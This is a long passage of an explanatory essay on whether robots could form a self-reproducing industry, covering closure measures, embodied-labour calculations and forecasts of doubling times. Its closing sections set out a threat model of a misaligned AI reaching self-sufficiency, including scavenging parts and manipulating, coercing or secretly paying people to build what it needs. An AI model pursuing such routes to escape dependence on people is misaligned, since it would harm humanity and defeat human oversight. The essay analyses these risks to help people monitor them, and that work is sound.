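3. C attaches another copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

There are now two complete machines, each with its own description. This works because A follows the description as instructions, while B just copies it, as a photocopier would. The description therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

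If the description also covers some other product, D, the machine makes a D each time it copies itself. A robot industry would need this ability, since nobody would pay for an industry that made only more of itself. Von Neumann also thought that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts.

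Von Neumann's argument shows that a self-copying machine is logically possible, but he assumed the parts were supplied and ignored the energy the machine would need. He said that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. How impressive the copying is depends on how complete the parts already are, as with final assembly in a robot plant. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

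### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA summer study of 1980 proposed landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon, although estimates for the individual systems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. Robots would pave a platform, put up a canopy of solar cells and assemble a factory 120 metres across, all within a year. The factory would then dig up lunar soil and use it to expand.

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must make all its own parts, power the work and control it. It has to produce every kind of part in large enough numbers and fast enough. If a factory can make every type of bearing it uses, but only half as many as it needs, it will stop after copying half of itself.

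Each gap in the design requires a new machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Whether this process ends depends on how many new parts are needed to make each part. Suppose a factory has 1,000 parts, and making each one requires half a new part on average. The designers add 500 parts, then 250 to make those, then 125, and end up with 2,000 in total. If each part requires 0.9 new parts, the total is 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach full closure. Nobody knew how small a complete "machine economy" could be, and the study did not answer that question.

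The study's own closure estimates cover chemical elements. Its designers worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. By processing 2 to 14 kilograms, it could get more than 90% of its material by mass. The factory in the study used only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms to get all of its material. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry would need almost 3,000, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore thought it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts".

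These numbers are based on whether the soil contains the right elements, not whether the factory could turn them into a ball bearing. Other studies of the time estimated that industry in space could supply 90–96% of its own needs, also measured by mass. The likely imports were chips, bearings and precision instruments, which are light but take a lot of work to make.

### How closure changes with the measure

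The best real example of a machine that makes some of its own parts is RepRap, a cheap desktop 3D printer that melts plastic and deposits it in thin layers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the first copy was working by May 2008. The first part it printed was a timing-belt tensioner for itself, which took about 20 minutes. By 2010 there were roughly 4,500 printers derived from the design, although many couldn't make a significant share of their own parts.

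RepRap printed 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up 73% of all the pieces, so counting them lowers the share to 13%. The printed parts contained 1.2 litres of plastic, which weighed at most about 1.5 kilograms, or 11% of the machine's 14-kilogram mass. RepRap could not make its motors or chips, and its designers deliberately left all assembly to people.

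In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) thought the 48% could rise to 67% fairly soon, and to 94% with three new print heads for resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible plastic. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics. A printer can't print without these parts, so even at 94% its owner would have to buy them to make a working copy.

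A humanoid would have the same problem. In the invented example below, the robots' own industry makes everything except the chips, circuit boards and magnets.

| Measure | Whole robot | Bought from outside | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 60 kg | 3 kg | 95% |
| Value | $50,000 | $15,000 | 70% |
| Number of parts | 3,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

If the outside supply stops, the industry can build no more robots, however closure is measured. Closure by mass is still useful because it shows how easily a company could ship or store what is missing. At 3 kilograms per robot, a stock for 100,000 robots would weigh 300 tonnes and fit in one warehouse. The plants could run for years on that stock, but not indefinitely, and they would also need new chips for their own machines.

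None of these measures includes human labour. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) relay the argument that US factories prove full closure is possible, because together they make more factories. They also describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and timber and made its own iron, steel, glass and tyres. The complex came close to making every part of its cars, according to Freitas and Merkle, but it employed about 100,000 people at its peak.

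US factories now import many of their chips and machine tools, so the world economy is a better example. It has full closure by mass, value and number of parts, since it buys nothing from outside. Freitas and Merkle call a system self-replicating if it makes all of its own structure, even if people control it. By that definition, the world economy has been self-replicating for a long time. It isn't a self-reproducing industrial base in the sense used here, because people do much of the work. To measure how far a robot industry is from being one, we have to count the hours of human labour it still needs.

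### Adding up the hours

Embodied labour is all the human work behind a product, including the work in its parts, its materials and the machines that made them. Counting it one supplier at a time never quite ends, because industries buy from each other in circles. A steel mill uses machines made of steel, for example. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began to describe these purchases in a table, which makes it possible to add up the whole circle at once:

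total hours = l(I − A)^-1

In this formula, l is a list of the direct human hours needed to make one unit of each product. A is a table of the inputs used up in making each product, with one column per product. The column for robots, for example, gives the amount of every other product that goes into one robot. I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which plays the role of the number 1. The power of −1 means the inverse, the matrix version of dividing by I − A.

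The inverse equals the infinite sum I + A + A² + A³ + …. I stands for the product itself, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and each further term goes back one more step. Multiplying by l converts these quantities into hours of labour. The sum is finite if each term is small enough compared with the one before, the same condition that limited the parts list of the lunar factory.

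Here is an example with three products and **invented round numbers**. "Upstream goods" stands for materials, chips and machines.

| Needed to make one unit | Robot | Set of components | Unit of upstream goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets of components | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units of upstream goods | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Direct human hours | 40 | 120 | 6 |

The first three rows are A and the last row is l. A unit of upstream goods takes 6 hours of direct work and half a unit of other upstream goods. That half unit takes 3 hours of direct work and a quarter of a unit, and so on, so each unit takes 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 hours in total. A set of components uses 20 such units, or 240 hours, and another 120 hours of direct work. Final assembly adds 40 hours, so the robot takes 400 hours of human labour in all.

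### What automation would remove

If robots did all the final assembly, 360 of the 400 hours of human labour would remain, a reduction of only 10%.

| Work that robots have taken over | Human hours left per robot | Robots built with the same human hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1 |
| All final assembly | 360 | 1.1 |
| Final assembly and components | 240 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus 90% of upstream work | 24 | 17 |
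| Half of the work at every stage | 200 | 2 |

As the last row shows, halving human work throughout the chain saves more labour than removing all of it from final assembly and components. An improvement in mining trucks or chip plants may therefore save more than a humanoid that can plug in cables, even though robot makers would probably not present it as a step towards robots building robots.

Each hour of labour saved raises output more when fewer hours remain. Cutting the labour per robot from 400 hours to 240 lets the same workforce build about 1.7 times as many robots, while cutting it from 24 hours to 12 doubles the number. If building a robot took no human labour, only materials, energy and time would limit production.

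The robots that do the assembly also wear out, and the formula can include this. Suppose they work at a third of human speed and last 20,000 hours. Assembling a new robot then takes 120 robot-hours, or 0.6% of a robot's life. Replacing the zero in the top left corner of the table with 0.006 raises the total from 360 hours to about 362. Building replacements therefore adds little to the total, unless the robots are much slower or break much sooner. Human repair work would be extra.

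Extra machinery can matter more. If automating the component plants raised the upstream goods needed for each set from 20 units to 25, the upstream work would rise from 240 hours to 300. That increase would offset half of the 120 hours removed from the component plants. At 30 units, it would offset all of them.

### Do the proportions fit real industries?

No humanoid maker has published how many hours of human labour go into its robots, but similar figures exist for other products. *Appendix Table A2*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, gives the number of jobs supported by each $1 million of sales to final buyers. Direct jobs are in the industry that makes the product, and supplier jobs are in all the industries further back in the supply chain.

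| US industry | Direct jobs | Supplier jobs | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 10% |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 39% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 52% |

Carmakers buy most of their parts, so their 10% share best matches final assembly in the example. Machinery makers produce more of their own components. A robot maker that did the same would have 160 of the 400 hours in its own plants, or 40%, almost exactly the machinery industry's share.

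The split between assembly and components also looks reasonable. The US International Trade Commission's *Employment Changes in the U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry* counts about 176,000 jobs in vehicle manufacturing and 501,000 in parts in 2014, or 2.8 parts jobs for each job in vehicle plants, compared with three in the example. If a robot took 40 hours of labour in final assembly and otherwise matched the car industry, its components would take about 114 hours of labour and work further upstream about 263.

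This agreement is closer than the quality of the data justifies. Some parts workers make spares for old cars, and vehicle plants do more than final assembly. JAMA (2023), the Japanese carmakers' association, counts 107,000 direct US jobs and 499,000 at suppliers, which makes the direct share 18%. But its direct jobs include designers and head-office staff, and it has an interest in showing that its members support many other jobs.

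The think tank's method also has weaknesses. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* explains that the official tables leave out wear on machines and buildings. It adds this wear by assuming that all income going to owners of capital pays for replacements. Some of that income is profit, so the supplier count is probably too high. The official source of such data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, has been offline since February 2026, when the bureau removed its tables because of a possible error. The think tank used an older release.

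Humanoids also contain more electronics and fewer standard parts than cars, and makers build far fewer of them, so a larger share of the work may be in components. Final assembly could take longer than 40 hours. If it took the 90 hours that Agility planned for RoboFab, and everything else stayed the same, it would make up 20% of the total. The direct share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%, but a figure near 100% would be hard to justify.

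The total of 400 hours is probably too low for today's robots. At 1,800 hours a year, 400 hours is 0.22 of a full-time job. Based on the car industry's ratio of jobs to sales, a product containing that much labour would sell for about $43,000. Based on the machinery industry's ratio, it would sell for about $31,000. Both figures would be somewhat higher at today's prices. The parts for Agility's Digit 4 cost about $125,000, so they probably took around 1,000 hours or more to make. Chinese suppliers pay lower wages, so each dollar of their parts may contain even more hours of labour.

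The formula also leaves out work that a company does once for all its robots. Figure has about 500 employees. If each works 1,800 hours a year, together they work 900,000 hours, or 900 for each of the 1,000 Figure 03s the company had built by November. People were also uploading about 117,000 hours of training video a day, or 117 hours for each of those robots. That is almost three times the 40 hours of final assembly in the example, although many of the people filming would have done the chores anyway. Spread over a million robots, both amounts would be very small per robot.

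### Would a simpler robot be easier to copy?

Today's humanoids were not designed to be easy for robots to make. If the last few percent of closure are so hard to reach, engineers could design a cruder robot that needs fewer kinds of parts and materials. Freitas and Merkle cite a supporting point, that a machine that copies itself only has to be able to build what it is made of, whereas von Neumann's constructor could build everything.

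In the lunar designs, cutting the number of elements from 84 to 18 reduced the soil needed for full closure by a factor of 66. The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian proposed a lunar factory that casts its parts in moulds, because castings can serve as new moulds. Freitas and Merkle point out that NASA's factory would also have shaped parts with lasers, and so would have had to make lasers.

RepRap's builders faced the same choice on a small scale. Some replaced the ball bearings in the second version with plain sleeves, which raised the self-made share from 48% to 57%. Gluing the printer together would have eliminated most of the fasteners but made the machine harder to repair, so Jones and colleagues kept the bolts.

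Using simpler parts would reduce a humanoid's performance more. Without rare-earth magnets, its makers could use ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide. These are only about a third as strong, so a motor has to be much larger to produce the same torque. Larger motors add weight, so the robot also needs stronger shoulders and legs. Cast gears have more play than ground ones, which makes precise assembly harder. Simple chips would be easier to produce but could not run a large AI model, so the robot would have to rely on a remote computer with advanced chips.

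A simple robot needs fewer outside parts, but slower work can cancel out that gain. Suppose a modern robot needs outside parts worth 5% of its cost, and a simple robot that costs the same needs only 1%. If the simple robot works a fifth as fast, five of them are needed to do the same job, and together they need just as many outside parts as the modern one. They also take five times as much material and energy to build. The simple design is worthwhile only if it reduces speed by a smaller factor than it reduces the need for outside parts.

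This trade-off is much easier for machines that don't walk. An arm bolted to the floor can have heavy motors, and a thick cast frame makes it steadier. A factory designed for self-reproduction would therefore probably use mostly fixed arms, carts and simple machine tools, and few or no humanoids.

A simple factory could also be a starting point. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. People would control the first machines remotely, and these machines would make only part of what they need. Each generation would make better machines than the last, until the industry reached full closure and could run by itself. In the smaller of two scenarios, it would then have 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots.

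On the Moon, this plan makes sense because shipping anything from Earth is expensive. On Earth, a crude factory would have to compete with good ones that already exist, and automating those step by step would be faster. Jones and colleagues note that almost no species survives entirely on its own, and they see no reason why a machine on Earth should. A robot maker that can buy a chip for a few dollars has no commercial reason to make it from sand. Only someone who wanted an industry that could survive without outside suppliers would pay for the last few percent.

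## Estimating how fast a robot-run industry could grow

Suppose a humanoid works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, so it does as much as a person would in 2,000 hours. If a new robot embodies 400 hours of labour, as in the example above, each robot could supply the labour for five more in a year. If the new robots started work as soon as they left the line, the population would double about every seven weeks, and one robot would become almost 150 within a year.

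Doubling time is the time that a robot population and the industry behind it need to double. When growth is steady, it follows from a short formula:

doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ growth rate per year

The growth rate here is the number of robots that each robot adds in a year, minus the share that wears out. If robots last five years, wear only lowers the rate from 5 to about 4.8. The amount of labour that goes into each robot matters more, and for today's humanoids it is probably 1,000 hours or more. At 1,000 hours, each robot could add only two a year, and the population would double every 18 weeks.

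### Why labour is the wrong limit

These figures assume that machines, materials and electricity are already available for every new robot. The 400 hours include the work of replacing worn-out machines, but not of building additional ones. To make twice as many robots next year, a plant needs twice as many workstations, and its suppliers need twice as many grinding machines, furnaces and power lines.

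Suppose that each working robot costs $30,000 and needs another $150,000 of equipment, including a share of the plants, mines and power stations. Together they produce $120,000 a year after the cost of materials and wear. That would cover the price of the robot alone in three months, which corresponds to a doubling time of nine weeks. Covering the price of both the robot and its equipment takes 18 months, so the doubling time is just over a year, even if the owners reinvest everything. Halving the price of the robot would shorten the doubling time by only about 8%.

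In the long run, the industry can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing essential input. If robot plants can double every nine weeks but chip plants need three years, robots will eventually pile up in warehouses for lack of computers. Inputs with more slack take longer to become a limit, and chips have far more slack than precision gears. Ten million humanoids a year would need less than 2% of TSMC's wafers, so robot production could double another five times before it used them all, if other buyers gave up theirs.

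Delays slow growth too, because the equipment starting work today dates from a time when the industry was smaller. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Binder describes this with one equation:

g = k × e^(−g × delay)

Here g is the actual growth rate and k is the rate without any delay. The table applies the equation to the labour calculation, with five or ten new robots per robot per year.

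| Delay before new robots and plants start work | Doubling time, k = 5 | Doubling time, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 1 year | 6.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 years | 9.5 months | 7.5 months |

Making the robots twice as productive halves the doubling time if factories take no time to build, but shortens it by only about a fifth if they take two years. A company that wanted to grow as fast as possible would at some point gain more from building factories faster than from improving its robots.

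Robots also have to be able to do every task. If they can do 95% of the 400 hours of work that goes into each robot, people still have to do the other 20 hours. Building a million robots a year would take only about 11,000 people, so the need for human workers wouldn't limit growth at first. But once the industry has hired everyone willing to do this work, it can't grow any further until robots learn to do more of it.

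*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper, examines such bottleneck tasks. As output grows without limit, either the amount of this work must grow without limit too, or an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing a physical task because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep doing it only if no amount of computing can replace them. The paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, so it doesn't show whether building robots involves one.

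### Growth while people still build the robots

Humanoid production is already doubling quickly, but people do most of the labor behind that growth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. The lower of the two industry totals for the first half of 2026, about 19,000, suggests a doubling time of roughly seven months. Denain and Rivière think this trend is a poor guide because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want robots for research or publicity.

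The current growth of humanoid production relies on workers, gears and money from a much larger economy. A self-reproducing industry would have to make all its own inputs, so it could well grow more slowly.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to create almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5–10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Reaching 5–10 million would mean doubling output about every seven months for five years. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots building robots.

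Historical comparisons make this pace look possible. In the Second World War, yearly growth in US fighter production went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But the US synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite huge government spending. Factory construction also sets a minimum delay. A new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, though converting a US car plant can take six to ten months.

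Precision gears would run out first. The current world supply of planetary gears, or of a sturdy type called cycloidal gears, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers bought it all. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 12 million strain-wave gears a year, five times the output implied by the claim at Tesla's shareholder meeting. If they are right, a million Optimus robots would need slightly more than current annual output, rather than six times annual output as the lower figure implies. They expect gear production to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

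Labour would not be scarce at this scale. The researchers estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. The upper figure is about 22 hours of labour per robot, which seems optimistic next to the 90 hours Agility planned for RoboFab. At 90 hours, the plants would need 500,000 people, still a small workforce for a global industry.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

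*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages of growth that would follow once AI can do the cognitive work of people.

1. AI directs human workers. It designs the products and factories and tells people what to do, step by step. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
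2. Robots replace the workers. Fully robotic factories build more robots and factories, and with today's physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom. By analogy with living cells, these could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The tenfold gain in the first stage is the hardest to accept. Wartime output of single products grew that much in a few years, but only because countries took factories and workers away from other products, and a whole economy can't grow that way. However, people whose office jobs had disappeared could move into factories and construction, and an AI with expertise in every trade could quickly make beginners useful.

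The second stage should speed up as the machines improve. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why self-reinforcing growth may be more likely in physical industry than in software. One reason is that factories that build factories multiply even if nobody improves the design, while software gets better only if someone finds new ideas.

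They also discuss the case for weekly doubling times and how natural resources would limit such growth. Bacteria show that self-copying can take only hours, but they don't make steel or carry electricity across a country. Nobody has built the kind of machine the third stage requires, so the doubling times for that stage are much more speculative than the one-year figure.

### Binder's calculation in detail

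Binder's yearly doubling comes from an extension of Leontief's method for adding up embodied labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) describes the economy with one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The list x gives the output of each of about 400 industries. Ax is what they use up in production, Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment each industry needs per unit of output. Whatever remains goes into new equipment, and every industry grows at the same rate, g. Von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. This mix contains far more machinery and metal production than today's economy.

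Binder adds two industries to the US data, one for robots and one for the computing that replaces people's thinking. In the central estimate, a robot costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock at full human speed. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The robot in the calculation above supplies only 2,000 effective hours a year, worth $60,000, and would take six months to pay for itself.

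That difference matters less than one might expect. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the central estimate, the economy would still double in just over two years, compared with about 14 months with free labour and today's working hours. Binder overstates the point elsewhere by writing that a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference, but the calculation clearly does not depend on cheap robots.

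The main estimates account for higher mining costs and average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The economy would double in 1.2 years if plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and it would double in nine months if they never stopped. People would also want to consume some of the output, and with one plausible savings rate, the doubling times lengthen to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth further.

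These are all maximum growth rates for an economy that has already reorganised. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to start at those rates. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AI could do all cognitive work, and double again two years later. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

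The third part of Binder's series finds doubling times of four to eight months by assuming that industries change how they produce. A robot-run factory doesn't need offices, for example. It would also be better off with a cheaper machine that lasts a few years than with one that lasts 30, because an economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the time the longer-lasting machine wore out. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers may also be a better model than a modern one with five workers and much more equipment.

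Each of these changes is plausible on its own, but no one has run an economy that combines them. Binder calls the collection a "grab bag" and expects little more speed from existing methods. A commenter on the same essay estimated five weeks by assuming that factories could be a fifth of the normal size and that most processes in them would run five times as fast. This estimate is much less certain, because some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up when it shrinks, and tiny gears would need even finer tolerances.

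| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour alone, from the calculation above | Robots, if everything else is free | 7 weeks |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoid production by people, 2022–2025 | 6 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar, second stage | Robots and their factories | About 1 year, then faster |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | Automated economy that reinvests everything | 9 months to 1.2 years |
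| The same, with consumption | Automated economy | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | The same economy with changed production methods, all reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how fast the US economy would grow if AI systems surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Robots in this scenario could help in any home or factory. The economists forecast that output would still grow only 3.5% a year, doubling in about 20 years.

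Binder and the economists are forecasting slightly different things. Binder measures physical output, while the economists forecast GDP, which depends on prices. The survey also describes robots that "can assist", while Binder assumes that they replace all human workers. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, both forecasts could be right, at least for a while. Binder accepts that growth may stay slow, but only if full automation doesn't happen. The economists' reasons for caution include slow adoption, policy and infrastructure, and other sceptics have made similar points in more detail.

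Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, thinks physical technology always takes longer than people expect. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Lee describes a visit six years earlier to a company with small delivery robots. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Lee expects a gap of 10 to 20 years between a humanoid that can do everything a person can and hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable ones.

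Binder replies that slow adoption only postpones fast growth, and that the calculation already includes construction delays. But it uses building times close to today's records, such as the 168 days Tesla needed for its Shanghai plant. Western factories usually take about two years to build, and construction is one of the hardest industries to automate. By the delay equation, if all equipment needed two years to start work, an economy that would otherwise double in ten months would take 22 months.

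Commenters on the first part of Binder's series thought that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of all the equipment the economy needs and that companies can make up for long lead times by expanding earlier, but admitted to not having studied chips in detail. Their small share of cost is weak evidence, because a robot is useless without chips, however little they cost. The government tables record purchases in dollars, so they can't show when only one company makes a certain machine. This omission is probably the most serious gap in the calculation, though robots could use older chips for much of their work.

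Regulation could slow construction for years, as the dispute over Terafab suggests. Binder argues in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that output could double every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. If two countries started with equal production and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect some governments to allow robot factories, but not all of them, and those that do would still need machines and materials from the others.

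The last common objection is that there wouldn't be enough demand. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for three or four doublings, if the people who want the goods can pay for them. After that, growth would depend more on competition between companies or on arms races, and it is much harder to say who would want the extra output.

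A reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is. That seems right. The calculation makes a doubling time of one to two years believable for an industry in which robots do every job, but it doesn't show when robots will be able to do that, or whether owners and governments would choose to grow that fast.

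### The argument from AI's dependence on people

The speed of growth matters for safety because AI systems need people until such an industry exists. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, makes this point in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that conflict with what people want, would need to reach that point before it killed everyone. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

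1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings, all of which eventually fail.
2. Only people can now do all the work of repairing and replacing them.
3. An AI that killed everyone would therefore stop running sooner or later.
4. An AI with long-term goals usually has to keep running to achieve them.
5. So such an AI, if it understood its situation, would not kill everyone before robots could replace them.

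The fourth step doesn't hold for every AI. A system with a short-term goal might not need to be running a year later, and one that misjudged its abilities could act too early. The conclusion also covers only human extinction. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did important physical work for it.

Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient differ widely. Cotra thinks it is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the robots' hands, reliability and repair costs are also far from good enough.

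### Could a much smaller base be enough?

An AI wouldn't need to keep the whole world economy going. It could shut down most data centres, run fewer copies of itself and take spare parts from everything people had left behind. Cotra notes that AI systems could also make themselves more efficient, fitting more copies on the same chips. Solar panels can run for decades with little maintenance.

Scavenged parts might last for years. Suppose 1,000 humanoids kept a data centre and its power supply running, and each wore out 12 hands a year, as in the earlier example. If they could collect 100,000 good hands from 50,000 abandoned robots, the supply would last about eight years. In that time they would have to learn to make hands or find a way to do without them. The robots could scavenge chips too, since the AI would have the world's data centres to itself.

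This weakens the third step, because "sooner or later" could mean a decade or more. But the robots would have to find those parts, transport them, diagnose unexpected faults and eventually build new machines. The best published tests show humanoids plugging in one kind of connector or folding towels, so a group of them would probably fail at this today. The objection will strengthen as robots get better at repairs, even if no one builds a closed industrial base.

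Lee also points out that much of the chip industry's knowledge is in the heads of thousands of specialists who each know how one particular machine behaves. If everyone in the industry disappeared, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on much of this work because doing so is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might skip robots and develop tiny machines based on biology. That would avoid most of the limits described here, but it requires inventions nobody has made.

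### Could an AI get people to help?

Planned Obsolescence points out that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. The work needn't require much skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, describes a superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Lee thinks a society in which people with cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

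Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. No one could coerce that many in secret, and the workers could strike, sabotage equipment or leave. If the number fell to a few thousand, forced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

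An AI that pays people to work for it is harder to guard against than one that forces them. Figure already pays people in many countries to film themselves. An AI with enough money could order parts and construction work through ordinary companies, since most suppliers never ask what their customers ultimately want. It would still need these people alive, so the argument about extinction stands for now, but its dependence on them offers much less protection against an AI whose goal is only control.

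### Would companies build the base anyway?

A misaligned AI might only have to wait for people to automate industry. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo adds that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

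Lee expects companies seeking profit to choose simple machines over humanoids for most jobs, because a machine that does 95–99% of the work, with a person doing the rest, will be cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. The person might carry parts to the machine or repair it. Lee also isn't sure that replacing the staff of a chip plant would make it run much faster. So far, no robot maker has announced a plan to remove people from the whole supply chain.

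But, as in the earlier labour calculation, each hour of human work saved raises output more when fewer hours remain. If people did only the last 1% of the work and there was no one left to hire, halving their share could double output. Companies would then pay a lot to automate jobs that aren't worth automating today. Lee's mixed factories could last for many years while growth is modest, but the pressure to automate their remaining human jobs would be strongest in a boom like the one Binder describes.

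This is the most important of the three objections because it requires neither a secret plan nor a security failure. Thousands of separate business decisions would end the dependence, without any company needing to aim for a self-reproducing industry.

### Signs that the gap is closing

Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoids there are, what they can do and how good their hands are. Lee pays particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain, whatever the machines looked like. The table combines their suggestions with measures from the plants and calculations above.

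| Sign | Late 2026 | What would show the gap closing |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per robot, suppliers included | Unpublished, probably 1,000 or more | A large fall at steady output |
| Repairs | People do them | Robots diagnose and fix most faults in other robots |
| Time a plant runs without people | About 60 hours at Fanuc's machining plants | Months, at a chip plant or power station |
| Factory construction | At least 6–9 months in China, often over 2 years in the West | A few months, with mostly robotic crews |
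| Precision gears | Enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year | Output doubles every year without more workers |
| Machine tools and moulds | People build and fit them | Robots build the machines that make robot parts |
| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | Under a million, then under 100,000 |

The last row matters most for safety, and no one has measured it properly. Cotra proposes mapping the whole supply chain behind AI, from mines to data centres, and recording whether people or machines do each job. Someone could repeat the survey every year.

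In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three points on the way to a robot-run industry. At "adequacy", machines could just barely keep an industry producing if all the people left. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", the people would only get in the way. An AI would start to become independent of people at adequacy, but removing them then would still be so disastrous for output that no business would consider it. We would therefore be unlikely to notice adequacy from how companies run their plants. Engineers could look for it by keeping people out of one plant at a time for weeks and recording what stops first.
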